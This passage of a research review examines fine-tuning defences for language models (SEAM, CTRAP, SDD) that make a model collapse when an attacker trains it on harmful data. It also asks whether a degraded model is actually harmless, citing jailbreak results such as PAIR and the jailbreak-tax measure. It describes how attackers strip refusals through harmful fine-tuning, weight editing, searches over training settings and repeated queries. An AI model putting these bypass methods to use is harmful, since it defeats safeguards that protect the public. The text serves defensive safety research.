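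Training on the coupling term is difficult because it requires knowing how the gradients themselves change when the weights change. Those rates of change form a matrix, the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 49 billion billion entries. With $H_a$ and $H_b$ as the Hessians of the two losses, the gradient of the coupling term is

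$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}=\frac{H_a(\bar g_b-c\,\bar g_a)}{\|g_a\|}+\frac{H_b(\bar g_a-c\,\bar g_b)}{\|g_b\|}$$

A bar means that the gradient has been scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the cosine. The formula never needs a whole Hessian, only its product with one particular direction $\delta$. Wang and colleagues estimate this product by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

$$H_a\,\delta\approx\frac{g_a(\theta+\epsilon\,\delta)-g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

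For example, if a model has one weight and its gradient is $\theta^2$, the gradient's true rate of change at $\theta=3$ is 6, and the estimate with $\epsilon=0.001$ is 6.001. The error provably shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a tiny $\epsilon$ causes rounding errors. In the experiments, 0.001 worked, while 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more didn't.

The argument about gradients describes only a single small step from the prepared weights. Both gradients change as an attack proceeds, and they may not keep pointing in opposite directions, so experiments are needed to measure whether the damage accumulates over a whole attack.

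### SEAM's results

Wang and colleagues attacked SEAM models at the same five strengths they used on the undefended Llama 2 chat model. In one experiment, the attack used the same categories of harm that the defence had trained on. In another, the defence trained on 7 of the 14 BeaverTails categories and the attack used only the other 7. The table shows average percentage accuracy on the four multiple-choice tests, and harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

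| Training | Familiar harms: accuracy | Familiar harms: harmfulness | New harms: accuracy | New harms: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 5.0 | 50.9 | 3.8 |
| Weakest | 47.9 | 2.6 | 49.7 | 11.7 |
| Second | 42.7 | 3.1 | 47.7 | 1.5 |
| Third | 39.3 | 5.5 | 37.3 | 0.0 |
| Fourth | 25.8 | 0.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Strongest | 26.6 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 0.0 |

The strongest training reduced accuracy to 26.6% in both tests, about the level of guessing. In the test with new harms, accuracy started at 50.9%, so the model lost about 94% of its above-chance score. The results for attacks with familiar harms are averages over 20 runs with different seeds. Their standard deviation was at most 1.4 points at any strength, so the collapse is reliable, at least for these attacks.

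After the two weakest attacks, though, the models gave few harmful answers and kept most of their competence, so collapse doesn't explain the low harmfulness at those strengths. The models must have resisted the harmful training, as the unlearning term was designed to make them do. Only the stronger attacks caused the severe damage that gives the method its name.

The defence also failed once by Wang and colleagues' own standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its accuracy stays above 30%. After the weakest attack with new harms, the defended model had a harmfulness of 11.7 and an accuracy of 49.7%. The failure was mild, since the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 27.1 after the same training.

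SEAM had little effect on normal use. Before any attack, it lowered average accuracy from 51.6% to 50.8%. After harmless fine-tuning on specific tasks, the SEAM model scored 94.4% at judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 94.0% for the undefended model. On GSM8K, it scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model.

Unlike the SDD paper, this study gives all six scores needed to separate the defence's effect from ordinary forgetting, though only for the second-weakest attack. After harmless fine-tuning with the same settings, the SEAM model scored 51.5%, 8.8 points more than after harmful fine-tuning. For the undefended model, the gap was 0.6 points. The defence therefore accounts for about 8 points of lost accuracy at that attack strength. The harmless data came from a different source, so some of the gap may reflect style rather than harmfulness, but the same difference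 in style barely affected the undefended model.

### When most of the data are harmless

SEAM models didn't collapse when Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into mostly harmless data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, accuracy was 50.8%, and harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Accuracy stayed between 50.7% and 52.6% across all the mixtures, so the figures show no clear sign of the gradual loss of competence that Wang and colleagues describe as the harmful share grows.

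Opposing gradients can explain why the model neither collapsed nor became very harmful. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.96, and a training batch is one fifth harmful. The combined gradient is $0.2\,g_a+0.8\,g_b$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the two losses by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\approx-\eta\,(0.8-0.2\times0.96)=-0.61\,\eta$$

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\approx-\eta\,(0.2-0.8\times0.96)=+0.57\,\eta$$

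The harmless examples outweigh the harmful ones, so the model gets better at harmless text and worse at producing harmful answers, and the coupling protects the model without destroying it. This simplified calculation covers only one step, but it fits the measurements better than the idea that any amount of harmful data triggers a collapse.

### Removing the coupling

SEAM's ablation experiment bears most directly on the cause of the damage. Wang and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time and repeated the attacks.

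| Term removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Coupling | Competence largely survived the attacks |
| Unlearning | Attacks still damaged competence, but less |
| SFT on refusals | Competence was close to chance level, probably because the defence training itself had destroyed it |

Without the coupling term, the same attacks no longer destroyed the model's competence. The unlearning term made the damage worse but couldn't cause it alone. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with only the coupling term, and harmful fine-tuning still damaged them if $\epsilon$ was well chosen. So within SEAM, the coupling seems necessary for the collapse and sufficient for at least some of it.

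This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the SDD paper's claim, that pushing down refusals is enough to ruin a model. SEAM trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and the undefended Llama 2 chat model refuses them too, so harmful fine-tuning works against refusals in both. Only the SEAM model collapsed. The version of SEAM without coupling had also trained on refusals, and it kept its competence. The model that collapsed differs from the other two in how its developers had arranged its weights beforehand.

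The ablation doesn't test the more specific idea behind SDD that losing varied, high-quality prose does more damage than losing refusals, because none of these models originally responded to harmful prompts with such prose. Chen and colleagues could test SDD convincingly in the same way, by removing the unrelated answers and keeping everything else.

Without refusal training, the defence pushed down harmful answers but raised no others in their place, and the model lost its general competence. This fits the earlier evidence about gradient ascent. However, the defender applied this downward push, and it acted on harmful answers rather than safe ones.

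Wang and colleagues also plotted the gradients of one group of weights in the middle of the network for 100 harmful and 100 harmless batches of text. In the plot, the two kinds of gradient overlapped for the undefended model and pointed in opposite directions for the SEAM model. This agrees with the intended mechanism, but the plot leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most, because harmful and harmless text already differ along it in every model. The ablation is better evidence because it removes the mechanism and measures the effect.

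Hossain and colleagues did not include SEAM among the seven defences they rebuilt. Wang and colleagues tested it against attacks with different optimisers, amounts of data and training methods, and report similar results for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. But trying a few chosen attacks is a weaker test than searching for fine-tuning runs that leave the model competent, which is the kind of test SDD failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work should study attacks designed to preserve the model's capabilities.

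### Training for collapse after a harmful step

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", aims for one particular kind of failure: a model that answers everything by repeating a fixed word, such as "error". Yi and colleagues measure how close a model is to this state with a collapse loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(e\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

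Here $e$ is the fixed word, and the average is over ordinary conversations with prompts $x$ and answers $y$. At each position in an answer, the formula uses the probability of $e$ instead of the probability of the word that belongs there. A low collapse loss means the model has collapsed. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.9 at every position, the loss is 0.11, while a working model might give it a probability of 0.00001, which makes the loss 11.5.

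A released model has to work normally, so Yi and colleagues don't minimise this loss at the model's current weights. They minimise it at the weights that the model would have after one step of harmful fine-tuning:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}\bigl(\theta-\alpha\,g_h(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first term is normal training on refusals and helpful answers. In the second, $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step and $\lambda$ is the weight of the trap. During training, the method computes the harmful gradient, simulates one step against it, and measures the collapse loss at the resulting weights. It then adjusts the current weights so that the model behaves well now but would move towards repeating "error" after the step.

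For a small step, the trap term is approximately

$$\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}(\theta-\alpha g_h)\approx\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle g_h,\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}(\theta)\rangle$$

Training can lower the right-hand side by making the two gradients point in the same direction, so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step towards repeating "error". This resembles SEAM, which makes the harmful gradient oppose the gradient for harmless text in general. But training can also lower $\ell_{\mathrm{collapse}}(\theta)$ itself, which would break the model before release, so the normal training term has to prevent this. CTRAP also simulates only one harmful step, while an attack takes many, so experiments are again needed to check whether the model keeps moving towards collapse.

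### A collapse loss that moves the wrong way

Yi and colleagues' main evidence for the trap's mechanism is a set of curves showing the collapse loss during fine-tuning. They report that the loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning and stays low during harmless fine-tuning, which they interpret as the trap activating only in the harmful case.

Both interpretations contradict the formula. A rising collapse loss means that "error" is becoming less likely, so the model is moving away from the intended collapse. A low loss during harmless fine-tuning would mean that the model was already repeating "error" to harmless users. But the description of the method has the direction right, with training meant to produce a low collapse loss after a harmful step.

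Both readings are reversed in the same way, so the most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. If the curves show the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, for example, a rise during harmful fine-tuning would mean lost competence, and a low, stable value would mean that the model still works. Yi and colleagues' conclusion would then be correct. Alternatively, the models may have degraded in a different way from the one the trap was meant to produce. As published, the curves can't support the claim that harmful fine-tuning drives the model towards a fixed word.

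Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma2-9B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, and claim that it protects best among the methods they compared, with no loss of performance on harmless tasks. Their main measures are the accuracy of models fine-tuned on harmless tasks and two scores for harmful output. They don't measure general competence after an attack, so a low harmfulness score could come from a model that has collapsed or from one that still refuses.

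CTRAP also assumes that a company runs the fine-tuning, so the attacker chooses the data but not the training method or the step size. This setting is easier to defend than one where the model's weights are released. SDD models kept their competence when Hossain and colleagues could search over the training settings, and an attacker with a CTRAP model's weights could search in the same way.

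## Whether a degraded model is a harmless one

A model that produces only unconnected words can do very little harm. But many damaged models still write fluent text, and some of that text is harmful or dangerously wrong. A low benchmark score is not enough to tell which kind of damage a model has.

### The argument

Chen and colleagues briefly argue that a sufficiently degraded model is safe even though it no longer refuses. A model that has lost its general competence, they reason, responds irrationally to every instruction, and when the instruction is harmful, "irrational responses are harmless while rational responses are harmful".

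The conclusion follows only if "degraded" means the same thing throughout the argument. The argument requires a model that responds irrationally to everything, but the experiments measure lower scores on multiple-choice tests. A model can score poorly on those tests and still respond sensibly to some requests. Luo and colleagues' LLaMA model, for example, fell to chance level on knowledge questions after training on tasks such as writing headlines, but it could presumably still write headlines. The argument also implicitly assumes that the damage lasts.

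Chen and colleagues' exception for prompts in the attacker's training data matters little, because an attacker who trains on those prompts must already have harmful answers to them.

### Three sample prompts

Chen and colleagues print replies to three prompts, two harmful and one harmless.

| Prompt | SDD model before the attack | SDD model after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| How to kill someone | A conversion of ginger from tablespoons to teaspoons | "The answer is C." |
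| How to hack into a computer | An explanation of a programming symbol | A flat denial that hacking a computer is possible |
| A biography of Sherlock Holmes | Fluent text about Holmes | Fluent text about Holmes |

After the attack, only the reply about killing looks irrational, and even that is a well-formed sentence. The denial about hacking is false but coherent, and in practice it works like a refusal. The reply about Holmes is on topic, so the model still interpreted a harmless request correctly.

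If these replies were typical, the attacked model would have kept much of its competence and would be unhelpful mainly on harmful prompts. That would be a very good outcome for a defender, but it isn't the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, and it fits poorly with the severe benchmark losses they report.

Three samples are too few to settle the question. If a model gave useful answers to 20% of harmful prompts, two chosen at random would both get useless replies 64% of the time. A reliable measurement would need several hundred harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar difficulty, such as a request for a scam email and a request for a payment reminder. Judges who didn't know which model had written each reply would rate its relevance, coherence and correctness. Uniform damage would lower the ratings by about the same amount for harmful and harmless prompts.

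### A rate of zero and a score above two

The SDD paper reports the mean score as well as the harmfulness rate. The rate counts only answers with the top score of 5, so an answer that scores 4 raises the mean but not the rate.

| Harmful examples | Undefended chat model: mean | SDD chat model: mean | SDD chat model: rate | SDD base model: mean | SDD base model: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 2.14 | 0% | 2.39 | 15.1% |
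| 10 | 3.58 | 2.14 | 0% | 2.66 | 15.1% |
| 50 | 4.52 | 2.57 | 0% | 2.67 | 21.2% |
| 100 | 4.54 | 1.57 | 0% | 2.97 | 18.1% |

The SDD chat model clearly did better than the undefended one after each attack. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its rate of 0% doesn't mean all its answers were harmless. After 50 harmful examples, its mean score was 2.57. Since no answer scored 5, at least 28% must have scored 3 or 4, even if all the others scored 2. Chen and colleagues don't describe these answers, which could be partly harmful, or could be irrelevant replies that GPT-4 had no clear way to score.

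The sample also seems to have been tiny. The SDD chat model's mean scores are all sevenths (11/7, 15/7 and 18/7), which suggests that the researchers used only seven prompts, or a small multiple of seven. A model that gives top-scoring harmful answers to 30% of harmful prompts would have about an 8% chance of giving none on seven prompts.

The base model is a more direct problem for the argument. Harmful fine-tuning reduced its MMLU score almost to chance, yet 15% to 21% of its answers in the harmfulness tests got the top score, which requires fulfilling the harmful request. The models in the two tests may have been fine-tuned on different amounts of harmful data, so the one that scored near chance on MMLU may not be the one that gave these answers. If the attacks were similar, the base model was both badly degraded and sometimes harmful.

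### Fluent answers that are wrong

StrongREJECT's ratings help separate compliance from usefulness. A reply such as "The answer is C." is not a refusal, but it should score 0 because it is neither specific nor convincing. The ratings do not measure accuracy, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a damaged model can still help an attacker must also check whether its answers are correct.

That is hard to do for a bomb recipe. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers, mainly in biology and maths. They did so by instructing the model to refuse, by fine-tuning it to refuse, or by rewording maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drugs. They then used eight kinds of attack to get past the refusals and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

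$$\text{tax}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{base}}-a_{\mathrm{jail}}}{a_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the accuracy of the original model, which doesn't refuse these questions, and $a_{\mathrm{jail}}$ is the accuracy after the attack, counting only the questions the model answers.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K school maths problems. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the first one complies, cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8.5% of the problems it answered. Fine-tuning the refusals away and filling a long prompt with examples of compliance both largely preserved accuracy. There was little relation between an attack's success at getting answers and the accuracy lost, and the 405-billion-weight version of the model fared no better than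 the smaller ones.

These results suggest that a model can lose its refusals without becoming incompetent. The refusals disappeared under several attacks, but accuracy fell sharply only under some of them, especially those that heavily rewrote the request. The fine-tuning result needs some caution for two reasons. The training data consisted of legitimate questions with accurate answers on the subject the model had learned to refuse, which would help keep its accuracy up, whereas an attacker's data may be much less accurate. The refusals were also new and covered a single subject, so they may have been easier to remove than ordinary safety training.

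The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used the model's existing safety training instead. PAIR and a related attack got answers to more than 99% of the reworded maths problems, and the largest drop in accuracy across the attacks was 26%. Other researchers have also found mixed effects. According to Nikolić and colleagues, Souly and colleagues saw lower MMLU scores when they applied jailbreaks to the questions, while a study of models carrying out harmful multi-step tasks found little loss with the one jailbreak it tested.

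One example from the study shows how a model can comply fully and still be wrong. The model correctly answered 20 to a problem about a worker's pay in kilograms of cargo, but refused when the cargo was changed to drugs. After a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation and the wrong answer, 7, with nothing to warn someone who couldn't check the arithmetic.

### How much damage would equal a refusal

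Even a large loss of accuracy protects people less than a reliable refusal does. Suppose an intact model refuses 99% of harmful questions and answers the rest with 90% accuracy, so that it correctly answers 0.9% of all harmful questions. A damaged model that answers 80% of the questions with half the original accuracy would correctly answer $0.80\times0.45=36\%$, which is 40 times as many. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 1% for it to be as safe as the intact model by this measure.

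An attacker can also ask again. If each answer has an 8.5% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, ten attempts produce at least one correct answer about 59% of the time. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Repetition helps only when the attacker can recognise a correct answer. A fraudster can run a malicious program to see whether it works, but testing a recipe for a poison is slower and more dangerous. The same loss of competence therefore protects against some harms more than others.

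### Harms that need little competence

The 14 categories of harm in SDD's training data range from weapons and financial crime to hate speech, incitement and self-harm. Instructions for a weapon are useless if the chemistry is wrong, but a model that can no longer pass a biology test may still produce thousands of insults or threats, since each needs only a few fluent sentences. Chen and colleagues also distinguish simple harmful requests from harder ones that need general ability. In their example of a simple request, the undefended model suggests using a gun after the attack, which requires no expertise.

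Another category is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, where a loss of accuracy doesn't reduce the harm and may increase it, because the false statements are the harm. A model that has lost medical knowledge but still sounds confident and helpful could recommend a dangerous dose. Faulty instructions for making a toxic substance might prevent an attacker from succeeding but still lead to injuries among people nearby.

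Irrelevant answers can be a problem too. The Llama 2 refusals that Wang and colleagues print suggest contacting a mental health professional or a crisis hotline. If someone in distress asks an SDD model about self-harm and gets a coffee recipe, the answer contains nothing harmful but offers no help. The SDD variant that opens with a refusal only partly fixes this, because its fixed opening sentence explains why the model won't answer but doesn't direct the person to any source of help.

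How much these harms matter depends on how easily people could cause them without the model. People can write insults themselves, so a damaged model mainly adds volume. Expert help with weapons is much harder to get elsewhere, and it is also the ability a damaged model is most likely to lose. Degradation therefore protects against some of the worst uses, but it protects less against harms that depend on fluency and scale.

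### What a collapsed model writes

SEAM gives the best evidence that severe enough damage makes a model harmless. Wang and colleagues print replies from a SEAM version of Llama 2 to two harmful requests. After the second-weakest of their five attacks, the model had lost some accuracy but still refused both requests in fluent English. After the second-strongest, its replies were long, unusable strings of punctuation and short words such as "to", "the" and "can".

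Their main harmfulness score comes from a classifier that tends to rely on affirmative words such as "yes" or "sure", so they also had GPT-4o judge the replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the SEAM model never scored above 2, while the undefended model scored 45 to 77.

The results for other models are less tidy. After the second-strongest attack, SEAM versions of two small models had these scores:

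| Model | Average accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with SEAM | 25.7% | 52.5 |
| Llama 3 3B with SEAM | 40.4% | 17.5 |

The Qwen model scored at chance on the multiple-choice tests but high on harmfulness. The classifier may have counted broken text as compliance, or the model may have lost the ability to answer test questions while still being able to write harmful text. The GPT-4o check was on Llama 2, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Reading a few dozen of the Qwen model's replies probably would.

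By Wang and colleagues' own rule, a model is compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its accuracy is above 30%. The Llama 3 model meets both conditions, and so does the 8B version after the second-weakest attack (harmfulness 12.6, accuracy 35.5%). Both were far less harmful than their undefended counterparts, whose harmfulness scores were above 77. But they had lost some competence and still produced some harmful answers, a combination that the argument from irrational answers does not cover.

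### Repairing a collapsed model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could repair a collapsed Llama 2 model. They trained it further on harmless data, harmful data or an even mix of the two, using what they said was 50 times as much computation as the original attack. Average accuracy had fallen from 51.6% before the defence to 24.5% after the collapse. The mixed data repaired the model best, but raised accuracy only to 25.8%, and harmfulness stayed at almost zero.

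They suggest that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model. That goes beyond the evidence, which covers one collapsed model and three attempts to repair it with the same training settings. But those attempts failed completely. A model that had merely forgotten how to format its answers should have recovered quickly, so the damage was clearly much deeper than formatting.

A permanent collapse offers limited protection, however, because an attacker who downloads a model's weights can keep a copy. If one training run ruins the model, the attacker loses the computing time of that run and can start the next from the original file. The public's protection depends on how hard it is to find any run that leaves the model both competent and harmful.

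Some of Wang and colleagues' other experiments are more informative about that. When they made the training steps much smaller, the collapse took longer but still happened. Before it did, two of the runs had harmfulness scores of 9.7 and 9.9 and accuracies of about 40%. In another test, they added harmless data as a second training goal to protect the model's competence. As they gave this goal more weight, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.6% and harmfulness from 3.1 to 9.4. The scores of 9.4, 9.7 and 9.9 are just below the researchers' limit of 10, so whether the defence counts as having held depends partly on their choice of limit. SEAM still reduced harmfulness substantially, since the undefended model scored 65.7 with the same added goal.

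A model that collapses under harmful fine-tuning is protected only against attackers who use that method. Wang and colleagues tried another known method, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly. It succeeded on 98% of prompts for the SEAM model and 99% for the undefended one. Further training on more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%.

### Honest users who trigger the damage

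A defence that can ruin an attacker's model might also ruin an honest user's. The people most at risk are those who work with material that resembles an attacker's data, such as moderators who train a model to recognise threats or security teams who study malicious code.

The tests so far are reassuring but narrow. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on harmless requests that sound sensitive. Its average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. SEAM models also kept their accuracy when harmful examples made up a fifth of otherwise harmless training data, so a few bad examples in a company's dataset probably wouldn't destroy its model.

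However, the test with sensitive requests used LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. Even harmful data did only limited damage to SEAM models under LoRA, leaving accuracy between 43.6% and 48.6%, so this test was unlikely to cause a collapse with any data. A stricter test would use full fine-tuning at the strengths at which harmful data destroyed the model, and would include legitimate work with harmful text, such as labelling real threats.

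A total collapse would be obvious because the model would produce gibberish. The user would lose the money spent on the training run and start again from the released weights. Partial damage is more dangerous because the model still sounds normal. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on overdose cases might not notice that the model's accuracy had dropped by several points, and might then rely on its answers.
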